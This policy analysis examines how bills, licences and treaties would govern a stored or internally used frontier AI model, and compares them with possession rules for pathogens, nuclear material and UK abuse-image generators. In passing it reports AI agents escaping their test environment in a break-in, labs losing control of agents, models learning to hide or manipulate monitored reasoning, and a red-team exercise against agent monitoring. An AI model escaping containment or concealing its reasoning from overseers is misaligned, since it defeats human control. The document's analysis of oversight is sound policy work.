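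For very large developers, the verifier must assess internal use as well as released products and report at least every six months. It must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment is easy to dispute for a withheld model, because the company could count the research the model speeds up as a benefit, while the public bears most of the risk. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

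**Emergency orders.** Section 8 is the strongest part of the bill. It lets the Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power covers every frontier developer, so a laboratory without revenue could receive an order too. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close to wait.
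2. A provisional order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the company. It lasts at most 45 days.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. If the Secretary then makes a written finding with the facts behind it, a final order can replace the provisional one. It lasts 90 days.
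5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, gives the same periods. The bill's text adds that if the company asks for a hearing, the provisional order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision, even if the 45 days are not over. If the company asked on the first day, it would have a decision by about day 31, and the Secretary would then have a week to issue a final order. If it waited until day 10, the decision could come on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days. Without renewal, the longest suspension is 45 + 90 = 135 days.

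The Secretary must lift an order early if the company meets the order's conditions or the risk has passed. An order can also limit use of the model without stopping it entirely, by barring only certain staff or tasks or by requiring specified safeguards. In version C, the Secretary could let a small team keep testing the model while the other employees stopped using it.

**What "imminent" means.** The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. On a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, and the disaster itself could be years away. In version C, a Secretary could reasonably find that such a risk exists today. A company would answer that "imminent" ordinarily describes something about to happen, that the literal reading makes the word nearly meaningless, and that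 Congress would not have put it in the section's title for no reason. The outcome might depend on whether a court follows the definition or the ordinary meaning.

Section 8 does not mention storage, even though the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, like California's, includes risks from storage. The Secretary could therefore conclude that stored weights pose a catastrophic risk and still have no power under Section 8 to act on them. In version A, an order would have nothing to suspend, because there is no development, deployment or internal use.

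The bill may not cover version A. It defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a frontier model has to be a foundation model. A model that nobody has run since training ended has arguably been neither made available nor used. However, the bill counts a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training, which makes little sense if the bill doesn't cover unused models. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "stored" to the definition.

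For version B, Section 8 avoids the dispute over whether testing counts as internal use, because it covers development as well.

An order to suspend use would leave the weights in place, since the bill gives no power to make a company delete them or hand them over. A suspended version C would become version A, and the risk of theft would remain. The Secretary could require better security as a condition of resuming use, but a company content to leave the model in storage would have no reason to comply.

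The bill would extend each suspension order to versions of the model that the company makes by further training, compression or merging with another model. This prevents a company from escaping an order by changing the model slightly and renaming it. The order would also cover later models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations.

This second rule has a gap that matters for version C. Suppose the employees have used the model to write its successor's training software and choose the experiments. The order would probably not cover the successor, because the suspended model's outputs helped with the training but were not the training data. It also would not cover a model that the company finished before the order arrived. The Secretary could name either model separately, but would need to know about it and find that it presented a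 risk of its own.

**Penalties.** Anyone who breaks an order faces a civil fine of up to $10 million per violation, and each day again counts as a separate violation. For the invented company, breaking an order for 90 days could cost $900 million, or 45% of a year's revenue. A person who deliberately breaks an order, or directs others to do so, could also go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison may matter more than the fines because it falls on the executives who decide whether to comply.

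If Congress passed the bill, Section 8 would be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the President, to limit the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not enforce an order issued on those grounds by any other means.

The bill would also override state laws on the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. Trahan's office gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. A state ban on dangerous internal use does not clearly fall into any of these categories, so a state might still be able to pass one.

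### SB 1047's limit on use

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have restricted how developers use their own unreleased models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. It would have barred a developer from using one of these models "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model, or to compliance with the law, if the risk of a critical harm was unreasonable. It would have barred release on the same condition. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk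 settings.

The ban would have applied at all times, whether or not an official had found an emergency. The developer would have had to judge the risk itself, and the Attorney General could have challenged that judgement in court.

Version C would have been unlawful if the risk was unreasonable. The training exemption covered only the training of the model itself, so the company could not have used it to defend research in which staff used the model to build its successor. New York's first RAISE Act, which the legislature passed a year later, had a similar ban but was less clear on this point.

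Version B would have been exempt if the evaluation was "reasonable", a word that New York's first version did not include. A test as poorly monitored as OpenAI's before the Hugging Face break-in might not have counted as reasonable. Without the exemption, the company would not have been allowed to run the test if the risk was unreasonable.

The bill had no ban for version A. But a developer had to protect its models against theft and misuse before it started training, and it had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which would stop the training and operation of the model and its variants without deleting the files.

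Fines were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. They applied only if the violation had caused injury, death, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If the invented company had spent $200 million on computing power for training, a first violation could have cost it up to $20 million. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to order the company to stop.

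### Research only with released models

Jacob Brinton, who estimated Anthropic's internal lead at about 5 points, proposes a simpler rule under which developers could use only publicly released models for AI research. A company could still train, keep and test a more capable model, but could not use it to help build the next one until it was publicly released. The rule is meant to prevent a cycle in which a hidden model speeds up work on an even better hidden model. Unlike most of the other proposals, it would not require anyone to decide how dangerous a particular model is.

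A company would lose the two-to-four-month lead that internal models seem to have over public ones, or more if it decided never to release a model. Versions A and B would remain legal, but version C would be illegal if the 500 employees do research on AI. The rule would not apply if they used the model to study proteins, even though the danger of misuse would be the same.

The rule's effect would depend largely on whether releasing a guarded version of a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, would allow the company's researchers to use the same weights without the guards. If it did, the company's staff would have access to much more than the public. If it didn't, researchers would have to work with filters designed for outside users. The rule would also give a company that wants to use its best model for research a reason to release it. Releasing a model with dangerous capabilities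 could do more harm than keeping it internal.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes opening internal models to competitors and outside safety testers, with a similar aim. A company would gain less from using AI to improve AI if its rivals could use each new model as well, so it would have less reason to hurry. No single company could easily keep the most powerful model to itself. With this access, other companies' safety teams could have examined the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in beforehand.

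If competitors can use a model, it is no longer internal. Under California's law, giving them access for their own work would count as deployment. Wider access would also mean more people who could misuse the model and more accounts for a hacker to try.

### Shared safety bars for further development

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposes turning company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". A network of outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

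The essay proposes that how far a company may scale up its models should depend on how confident it can be that they are safe. The rule would therefore start to apply during development, whether or not the company planned a release. The essay does not provide draft text for the rule, and it does not say where the safety thresholds should be or what would happen to a company that failed to meet one.

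Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported that Pachocki expects AI laboratories to slow down voluntarily. In his essay, he describes voluntary slowdowns as a stopgap until shared standards exist. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He defines alignment as getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards.

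The hard part would be deciding when a model had met the standard. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they act, and Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable for three reasons. The models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise those messages, and supervision may teach a model to hide things. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. A standard that depended on this method could become easier to meet as the method got worse.

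Pachocki also says the best argument against slowing down is that defenders will need very capable and well-aligned AI to protect computer systems against other AI, but he does not think this justifies racing ahead. He has a stake in the outcome, since OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher and would have to meet any bar that was set. That makes his support for binding limits more notable, but it is also a reason to wait for details, because a company that helped write the bar could set it at a level it already met.

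Version A would probably be unaffected, because the company is no longer developing the stored model. Version B looks like part of showing that a model meets the required standard. In version C, research that feeds into the next model would count as "continued development" and would have to stop if the company did not meet that standard.

### Licences

Unlike most rules, licensing requires a company to get a regulator's permission before acting, so the regulator does not have to discover a dangerous model and prove that it is dangerous.

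ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from a British campaign group, would turn the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute into such a regulator. There would be three licences:

- A **training licence** for any model above 10^25 operations. The applicant must show how it will reduce the risks and how it would shut the system down if they became unacceptable.
- A **compute licence** for data centres and cloud providers that can carry out more than 10^17 operations a second. They must track their hardware and know who their customers are.
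- An **application licence** for anyone who builds on a licensed model. The regulator would approve it automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

The compute licence would apply to a company long before it could train a model like the one in the test case. A data centre running at 10^17 operations a second would need more than three years to reach even 10^25 operations. The invented company would need about 350 times that speed to carry out 3×10^26 operations in 100 days. A regulator could therefore know about every data centre able to train such a model, even if the company never announced the model.

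ControlAI would also ban some kinds of AI outright, even below the computing thresholds. It would ban AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems, which would make version C illegal if the employees do AI research. It would also ban systems for which the developer cannot make a robust safety case, meaning a well-supported argument that dangerous capabilities are under control. A third ban covers systems that break out of their assigned environment. The Hugging Face agents did this during a test, so a company in OpenAI's position would have broken the rule.

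Under ControlAI's proposal, a new AI Security Board could order a model to be shut down. The proposal does not include fines or explain what would happen to the model's weights after a shutdown, or to models that companies had already trained when the law took effect. A shutdown order would have little effect in version A, where the model is already off. ControlAI cites the British government's promises to establish the Institute in law, but the proposal goes well beyond them.

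In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published draft legislation called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a US federal agency to issue permits for the most capable AI systems, with emergency powers to halt dangerous ones. The proposal combines advance permission, which ControlAI also proposes, with powers similar to those in Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. A permit system would cover a stored model only if it required a permit to hold the weights, not just to train or deploy the model.

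### A treaty that caps training

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI more capable than humans. Its draft international agreement, from November 2025, would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations and require monitoring of training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Countries would gather AI chips in declared facilities that inspectors could monitor, and would restrict research that makes AI more capable. No country has adopted the agreement.

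The hypothetical company's training run was 300 times larger than this cap would allow. If the agreement had been in force, the company would have broken it during training, before anyone had measured a dangerous capability or had to decide what to do with the finished model.

A training cap has much less effect on models finished before the cap began. The draft also limits further training of finished models, so a company could not freely improve an old one, but these limits do not cover keeping the old weights. If the world stopped training large models, the strongest existing ones would stay valuable for longer, and thieves would have more reason to steal them.

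### The test case under each proposal

The table assumes that each rule covered the invented company before it trained its model, and that the employees in version C do AI research.

| Proposal | Version A: weights in storage | Version B: internal testing | Version C: research by 500 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties based on what a model does | None | Apply if the test uses reduced safeguards | Apply |
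| Duties above a computing limit | None | Apply only to very large tests | Apply once the company reaches the limit |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No ban, and a doubtful right to request the weights | No ban, but the government may request the weights | No ban, but the government may request the weights |
| FRONTIER Act | Duties to secure the weights and report theft, if the bill covers an unused model; no suspension | Suspension possible | Suspension possible |
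| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Duty to protect the weights | Exempt if the evaluation is reasonable | Banned if the risk is unreasonable |
| Brinton's rule | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Pachocki's safety bars | Probably unaffected | Probably part of meeting the bar | Must stop if the company falls short |
| ControlAI's licences | Licence needed for training; no rule on the stored weights | Licence needed, and a shutdown possible | Banned |
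| Center for AI Policy's model law | Permit needed to develop the model | Permit needed to develop the model | Permit needed to develop the model |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training banned | Training banned | Training banned |

If a model already existed when the rule began, the training licence and the treaty's training cap would come too late, but the limits on use in the FRONTIER Act, SB 1047 and Brinton's rule would apply to it as much as to a new model. A legislature worried about the models companies hold today would therefore get more from a limit on use than from a stricter-sounding limit on training.

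Version A remains the hardest to regulate. Congress could add "storage" to the list of activities in Section 8, but there is no activity to suspend when nobody is running the model. The Secretary would need a different kind of order, such as one to encrypt the weights, move them to a more secure site, hand them over or destroy them.

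## How do possession rules work elsewhere in law?

In the United States, a laboratory that keeps the Ebola virus in a freezer needs a federal registration, and a company that keeps plutonium in a vault needs a licence, even if neither ever uses the material or passes it on. An international treaty forbids states from retaining biological agents that have no peaceful justification. The United Kingdom has made it an offence to possess AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images. A law can therefore cover something like version A of the test case, where the weights are only stored. Most of these regimes let a known holder keep the material for an accepted purpose, and few things are illegal for everyone to hold. That approach suits model weights fairly well, but many of its methods depend on counting or weighing a physical substance.

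### Registration for dangerous pathogens

American law on dangerous germs and toxins began by regulating transfers, much as AI law has. In 1995 an Ohio man ordered plague bacteria by post from a supplier of laboratory cultures. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring laboratories to register before sending or receiving the most dangerous agents. A laboratory that already held such agents and didn't send them elsewhere did not have to register. Congress closed this gap after someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators in autumn 2001, killing five people. The USA PATRIOT Act, signed that October, introduced criminal penalties for possessing such agents without a peaceful purpose, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. The US health department's rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002) then set registration and security requirements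 for possession and use as well as transfer.

*Registration and related security risk assessments*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the current procedure. With a few exemptions, nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate. The applicant must name a "Responsible Official". The Attorney General checks the backgrounds of that official, the organisation, and anyone who owns at least half of it or manages its work with the agents. The certificate covers one site and specific agents and activities, and lasts at most three years. The holder needs approval before changing any of these details. When the Responsible Official leaves, the laboratory may keep its agents only if an approved successor takes over.

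Staff with access to the agents need clearance too, and inspectors can arrive without notice. A laboratory must report a theft immediately, even if it later recovers the agents. When the government suspends or revokes a registration, the holder must stop work, secure the agents and follow the government's instructions for disposing of them. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act gives the government no such power.

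The list in eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins* has 36 entries, including Ebola, ricin and the smallpox virus. It also covers DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. The rules cover some toxins only above a certain amount, such as 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin. The health department can exempt a weakened strain, but the exemption ends if someone restores the strain's ability to cause disease.

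Separately from the list, section 175(b) of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that has no reasonable peaceful justification. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned an attack. In an early case in 2002, they charged Tomas Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut who had kept two vials of anthrax-infected cow tissue when he cleared out a broken freezer. They suspended the case in return for community service.

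Registration lets the government know who has a pathogen, but people who hold it lawfully can still misuse it. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory that worked on anthrax vaccines, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, although a later review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, the attack that did most to prompt these rules came from a laboratory that would have qualified for registration. Licensing frontier models would also leave a risk of misuse by insiders.

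### Licences for nuclear material

US nuclear regulations (10 CFR Part 70) treat possessing, using and transferring "special nuclear material" (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) as separate acts that each need authorisation. A company that only wants to store the material therefore still needs a licence. An applicant tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission how much material it wants, where it will keep it, what it will do with it and for how long. The Commission considers whether the applicant's staff, equipment and procedures are good enough.

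Security requirements rise with the amount. The strictest apply from 5,000 grams, under a formula that gives more weight to the materials that are easier to turn into a bomb:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts toward the limit only if it is in uranium enriched to 20% or more. Two kilograms of plutonium are enough on their own to reach the 5,000-gram limit, because each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5 grams. Anyone licensed to hold more than 350 grams of these materials must generally take an inventory of them at least once a year, and must report a theft or loss within an hour of discovering it. When a licence ends, the company must certify what happened to all the material.

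### The treaty that forbids states to "retain"

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, applies to governments. Under Article I, a state must never "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. Article II gave states nine months to destroy their existing weapons or divert them to peaceful use. Article IV requires each state to impose the ban within its own territory. In the US criminal code, section 175(b) uses much the same test as Article I.

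The Biological Weapons Convention has no list of agents, so it covers pathogens that nobody knew about in the 1970s. But the same vial can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intent, and the treaty has no inspectorate to check. The Soviet Union helped draft the Convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A purpose test for AI models would also still apply as the technology changed, but it would work poorly if the regulator had to take the company's word for its purposes.

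### The smallpox stocks

Governments have argued for 40 years about whether to destroy the last known samples of the smallpox virus. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. A year later the virus killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, who worked above a laboratory that studied it. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over. Since the mid-1980s the only official stocks have been at the CDC in Atlanta and at a Russian state laboratory, first in Moscow and since 1994 in Koltsovo, Siberia.

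WHO's experts proposed destroying both collections of smallpox virus in 1986. The first target date, December 1993, passed with the virus intact, and in 1996 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, chose 30 June 1999. In 1999 it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it extended the permission without setting a new date for destruction. Reviews in 2011, 2014 and 2019 also ended without a date. The assembly's resolutions do not bind the United States or Russia, so destroying the collections would still have needed their cooperation after a vote.

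Supporters of destruction point to Parker's death and argue that an accident or theft could restart a disease to which most people now have no immunity. Scientists have read the virus's genetic code and can do much of the remaining research without live samples. Some governments also object to two countries keeping samples when every other country gave theirs up.

Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus reply that other stocks may exist, in secret or by mistake. In 2014, staff at a US government site in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. If an enemy had the virus, doctors would need tests, vaccines and drugs that scientists had checked against live samples. Tecovirimat, a drug that US regulators approved for smallpox in 2018, came partly from such work.

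Both sides of the debate over keeping the remaining smallpox samples cite a Canadian experiment, announced in 2017, in which researchers rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Supporters of keeping the samples argue that destroying them would not remove the threat, while opponents argue that there is no reason to keep them because scientists could recreate the smallpox virus if they needed it.

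Whether to destroy the two collections depends mainly on how likely it is that someone else has the virus or could make it. If nobody else has it or could make it, the collections are the main danger. Otherwise, destroying them would remove only part of the danger and make it harder to prepare for the rest. The case for keeping them has weakened as better tests, vaccines and drugs have arrived, but both collections still exist.

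A developer that found a dangerous ability in its model could likewise argue that it must keep the weights to study defences against similar models. The smallpox dispute shows that a temporary research exception can last for decades when holders do not have to renew it. A legislature that let companies keep such weights for safety research could make the permission expire, as a select agent certificate does after three years, and require the company to justify each extension.

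The comparison with smallpox is weaker when it comes to what would be lost. Scientists have recorded the virus's genetic code, so that information would survive if the samples were destroyed. Deleting the only copy of a model would permanently destroy its weights, although the company could probably train a similar model.

### The UK offence on image-generating tools

The only one of these regimes aimed at AI comes from Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse (CSA) images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which clearly includes model weights.

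The government explains its reasons in a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Offenders were training ordinary image models on abuse material, or on pictures of a particular child, and some sold the results. The law already banned the images but not the adapted models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It also found a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

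The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. A defendant has a defence if they can prove any of the following:

- they received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time;
- they did not know, or have cause to suspect, what it was;
- they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings;
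- they acted for the intelligence services or for Ofcom, the communications regulator, as part of its online safety work.

Internet companies also have limited protection when they only carry or store files for users, as long as they promptly remove a generator once they know about it. A separate part of the Act lets ministers authorise other organisations to hold these tools for purposes such as testing.

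The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but on 25 August its official text still marked the offence, and the matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland, as not yet in force. The Act's commencement section lets the Secretary of State choose the starting date for England and Wales, and the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities choose theirs. Ministers have since started other parts of the Act. Mondaq's *Crime And Police Act 2026* (2026) reports that regulations of 2 September brought in new powers against anti-social behaviour from 26 October.

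Parliament did not ban possession of every harmful AI tool. For "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of people, the *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply as offences, but not possessing. Legislators therefore treated banning possession as a separate step, which they took only for the tools they considered worst.

The offence on abuse-image generators fits AI better than the older regimes in one respect. It applies to a tool that someone built or adapted for a particular purpose, so a court can look at the training data, the advertising and the maker's messages without having to measure everything the model can do. Hardly anyone has a lawful use for such a tool, and the few who do can rely on a defence or ask for permission. The government also states in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI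 developers", because it targets people who adapt models for abuse.

For the same reason, a similar offence on biological weapons would probably not cover the invented company. Its general-purpose model turned out to be good at biology, but nobody made it for weapons. The offence would cover a terrorist who trained an open model on weapons research. It might also cover a developer that deliberately trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to learn what a thief could do with the weights. Legislators would have to decide whether to protect such work, as ministers can under the British testing defence.

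### What would carry over to model weights

Writers on AI policy have so far mostly compared AI regulation to product approval and research controls. Anthropic based its safety levels on those used in biological laboratories. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares government approval of AI to aircraft certification, staged drug testing and nuclear reactor licensing. It takes from reactor licensing the idea of mandatory accident prevention, such as keeping models off outside networks and preventing theft of the weights. It also treats the Atomic Energy Act, which keeps sensitive nuclear research secret, as a precedent for classifying AI research. Its approval scheme covers training a model, releasing the weights and giving outsiders access, but not keeping a model. In its main nuclear analogy, computer chips correspond to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

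Rules on possession offer a closer comparison for a stored model. Six features recur in them, though not every regime has all six:

| Feature | Select agents | Nuclear material | Biological Weapons Convention | UK image generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Named agents and toxins | Named materials, by weight | Any agent without a peaceful justification | Tools made or adapted for abuse images |
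| Accepted purpose | Activities on the certificate | Activities in the licence | Protective and other peaceful purposes | Fighting crime, security work, authorised testing |
| Approved holder | Registered laboratory | Licensed company or body | None | Bodies that ministers authorise |
| Inspection | Without notice | Yes | None | Ordinary police powers |
| Discovery or loss | Immediate report of theft | Report of theft within an hour | No fixed duty | No long possession of unrequested tools |
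| Disposal | On government instructions | Certified when the licence ends | Destruction or peaceful use | No special procedure |

**The definition** is the hardest part to transfer to AI models. A laboratory knows that smallpox is on the list before it receives a sample, but a developer may learn of a dangerous ability only after training. A list of named models would also be out of date almost at once. The health department proposed its latest changes to the select agent list in January 2024 and finalized them nearly eleven months later. Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models in less than half that time. A list of dangerous abilities would stay current longer, but applying it would require tests.

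The select agent rules provide for laboratories that discover a listed agent only after they have it. A hospital laboratory that finds one in a patient's sample normally does not need a registration if it reports the find, keeps the agent secure, and destroys it or transfers it to a registered laboratory within seven days. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model could have a similar grace period, probably a longer one, to report the ability, secure the model, and either delete the weights or apply for a licence to keep them. For some experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug, a laboratory needs approval before it starts and may not keep what it produces without that approval. The equivalent for AI would be to require approval before large training runs.

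The rule on weakened strains also has a parallel in AI. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests is a little like a weakened virus, though its ability to do harm is usually much easier to restore. Any exemption for safer models should therefore depend on tests done with the refusals removed.

A test of **accepted purpose** would exclude very little if it applied to the weights alone. A kilogram of ricin is hard to justify, but almost any company can name a lawful use for a model that writes code and answers scientific questions. The law's test of quantity doesn't help either, because one copy of a model can do everything that a thousand copies can, given enough computing power. The purpose test would be more useful if it applied to access and safeguards. The invented company might easily justify keeping its model for research, yet struggle to explain why 500 employees need a version that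 will help with biological weapons.

**Requiring an approved holder** is the possession rule that suits frontier models best. Few companies can train these models, and the models need large data centres, so a regulator would have few applicants. A licence could name the site, the permitted activities and the staff with access, as it does for pathogens. Background checks could also cover the company's leaders, as they do at laboratories. Requiring prior approval for every change would work poorly because the models change so often.

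Inspection works less well for model files than for nuclear material. If someone steals a kilogram of plutonium, the next count will be a kilogram short, but a count won't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original is still there. Inspectors could examine locks, access lists and computer logs, but they would need another way to find hidden copies.

**Duties on discovery and loss** would transfer to AI models with little change. A company can report stolen model weights as quickly as stolen plutonium, and has at least as much reason to, since the thief can make more copies within hours. Unlike California's SB 53, the rules on pathogens and nuclear material require a report even when the theft has hurt nobody.

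**Disposal** is harder to confirm for a model than for a pathogen. A laboratory can sterilise a sample and test whether anything survived, but deleting one set of weights leaves any backups intact. A disposal rule must also define which derivatives it covers. US law bans private possession of the smallpox virus, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, and the ban extends to any derivative with more than 85% of its gene sequence. There is no accepted equivalent for a model trained on another model's answers, which may have learned the dangerous ability without containing any of the same weights.

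Disposal can mean converting something dangerous into a safer form. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from nuclear weapons into fuel for American power stations. A developer could likewise try to train the dangerous knowledge out of a model and keep the rest. But diluted uranium is expensive to enrich again, while further training might bring a model's dangerous knowledge back cheaply. In version A, a regulator could order the company to delete the original weights and keep only the safer version, but it would first have to test whether the dangerous ability was really gone.

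## Could a limit on retention be checked and enforced?

Inspectors could check much of what a cooperative company does with a model it has declared. But they would struggle to find a hidden model, and nobody can yet prove that a company told to delete a model has kept no copy. This is partly because officials may lack the legal power to ask about a model they have never heard of, and partly because a finished model is small enough to hide easily.

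### The regulator's information problem

To enforce a rule, officials normally establish that it covers a company, then demand information, compare it with what the rule requires, and penalise any breach. Kwon and Casper argue that this process fails at the first step for internal models. Whether the rule covers a company may depend on how much computing power went into training a model, what the model can do or how staff use it. Only the company knows these facts, and officials cannot make it reveal them until they have established that the rule covers it.

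Public models rarely cause this problem, because customers complain about them, researchers test them and competitors study them. Nobody outside the company can do any of this with an internal model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is circular in the same way, because the Department of Energy could request weights only from developers it already knew about.

This circularity is less of a problem in practice than in theory, because few companies can train frontier models and officials can already name most of them. But officials don't have a list of the models each company holds.

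Prosecutors also have powers that do not depend on AI law. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI about its security incidents and sued the company on 16 November 2026 under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, so the investigation did produce some information.

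No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta could ask about a break-in that was already public, but a subpoena is much less useful for finding a stored model that has caused no incident.

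### Registers of companies and models

Registration requires companies to come forward, so officials do not have to find them first. New York officials will be able to use disclosure statements, which developers must renew every two years, to identify which companies to question, but not which models to ask about.

A register of models would fill that gap if it covered models kept for internal use. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes one in which developers would list each model's size, training data, computing power, test results and security, and review the entry twice a year. But developers would have to register a model only before deploying it publicly, so they would never have to register one that stays internal. The main sanction, which requires outside users to check that a model is registered before using it, would put no pressure on a company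 whose model has no outside users. The proposed fines, a percentage of annual turnover, would still work against such a company.

An earlier deadline would solve most of this. A rule could require a company to register a model as soon as its training run passed 10^26 operations, which would cover version A of the test case, where the weights sit in storage. A dishonest company could still leave a model off the register. Its staff would be the most likely to notice, but only if they could see the register's contents, which McKernon and colleagues want to keep confidential. Publishing the models' names while keeping the technical details secret would let employees spot an omission.

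### Audits

An auditor can check whether a company's declarations are true. Ziosi and her co-authors defend an approach that depends on such checks, but Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in California's SB 53 for testing whether the summaries companies send are accurate. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Until then, audits of internal models in the United States are mostly voluntary.

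Voluntary audits have already exposed weak arguments. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

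Auditors can also test a safeguard by attacking it. METR lists an exercise from October in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

Certifying that a model is safe is much harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the test setting. An auditor can therefore be more confident that a company limits access to the weights than that the model would never misbehave. A law that set conditions on possession would be easier to audit if it required specific precautions, such as access records and isolated storage, than if it only required the model to be safe.

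### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The two companies have since carried out their pledges very differently.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had desks, company equipment and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The METR staff had no access to customer data, legally privileged conversations or the design of the models, although Anthropic said it could share design details when the risk justified it. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings, but it could remove information in categories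 agreed beforehand, and METR could say publicly if it thought the cuts excessive. METR did so, reporting that Anthropic had removed most of METR's most informative evidence.

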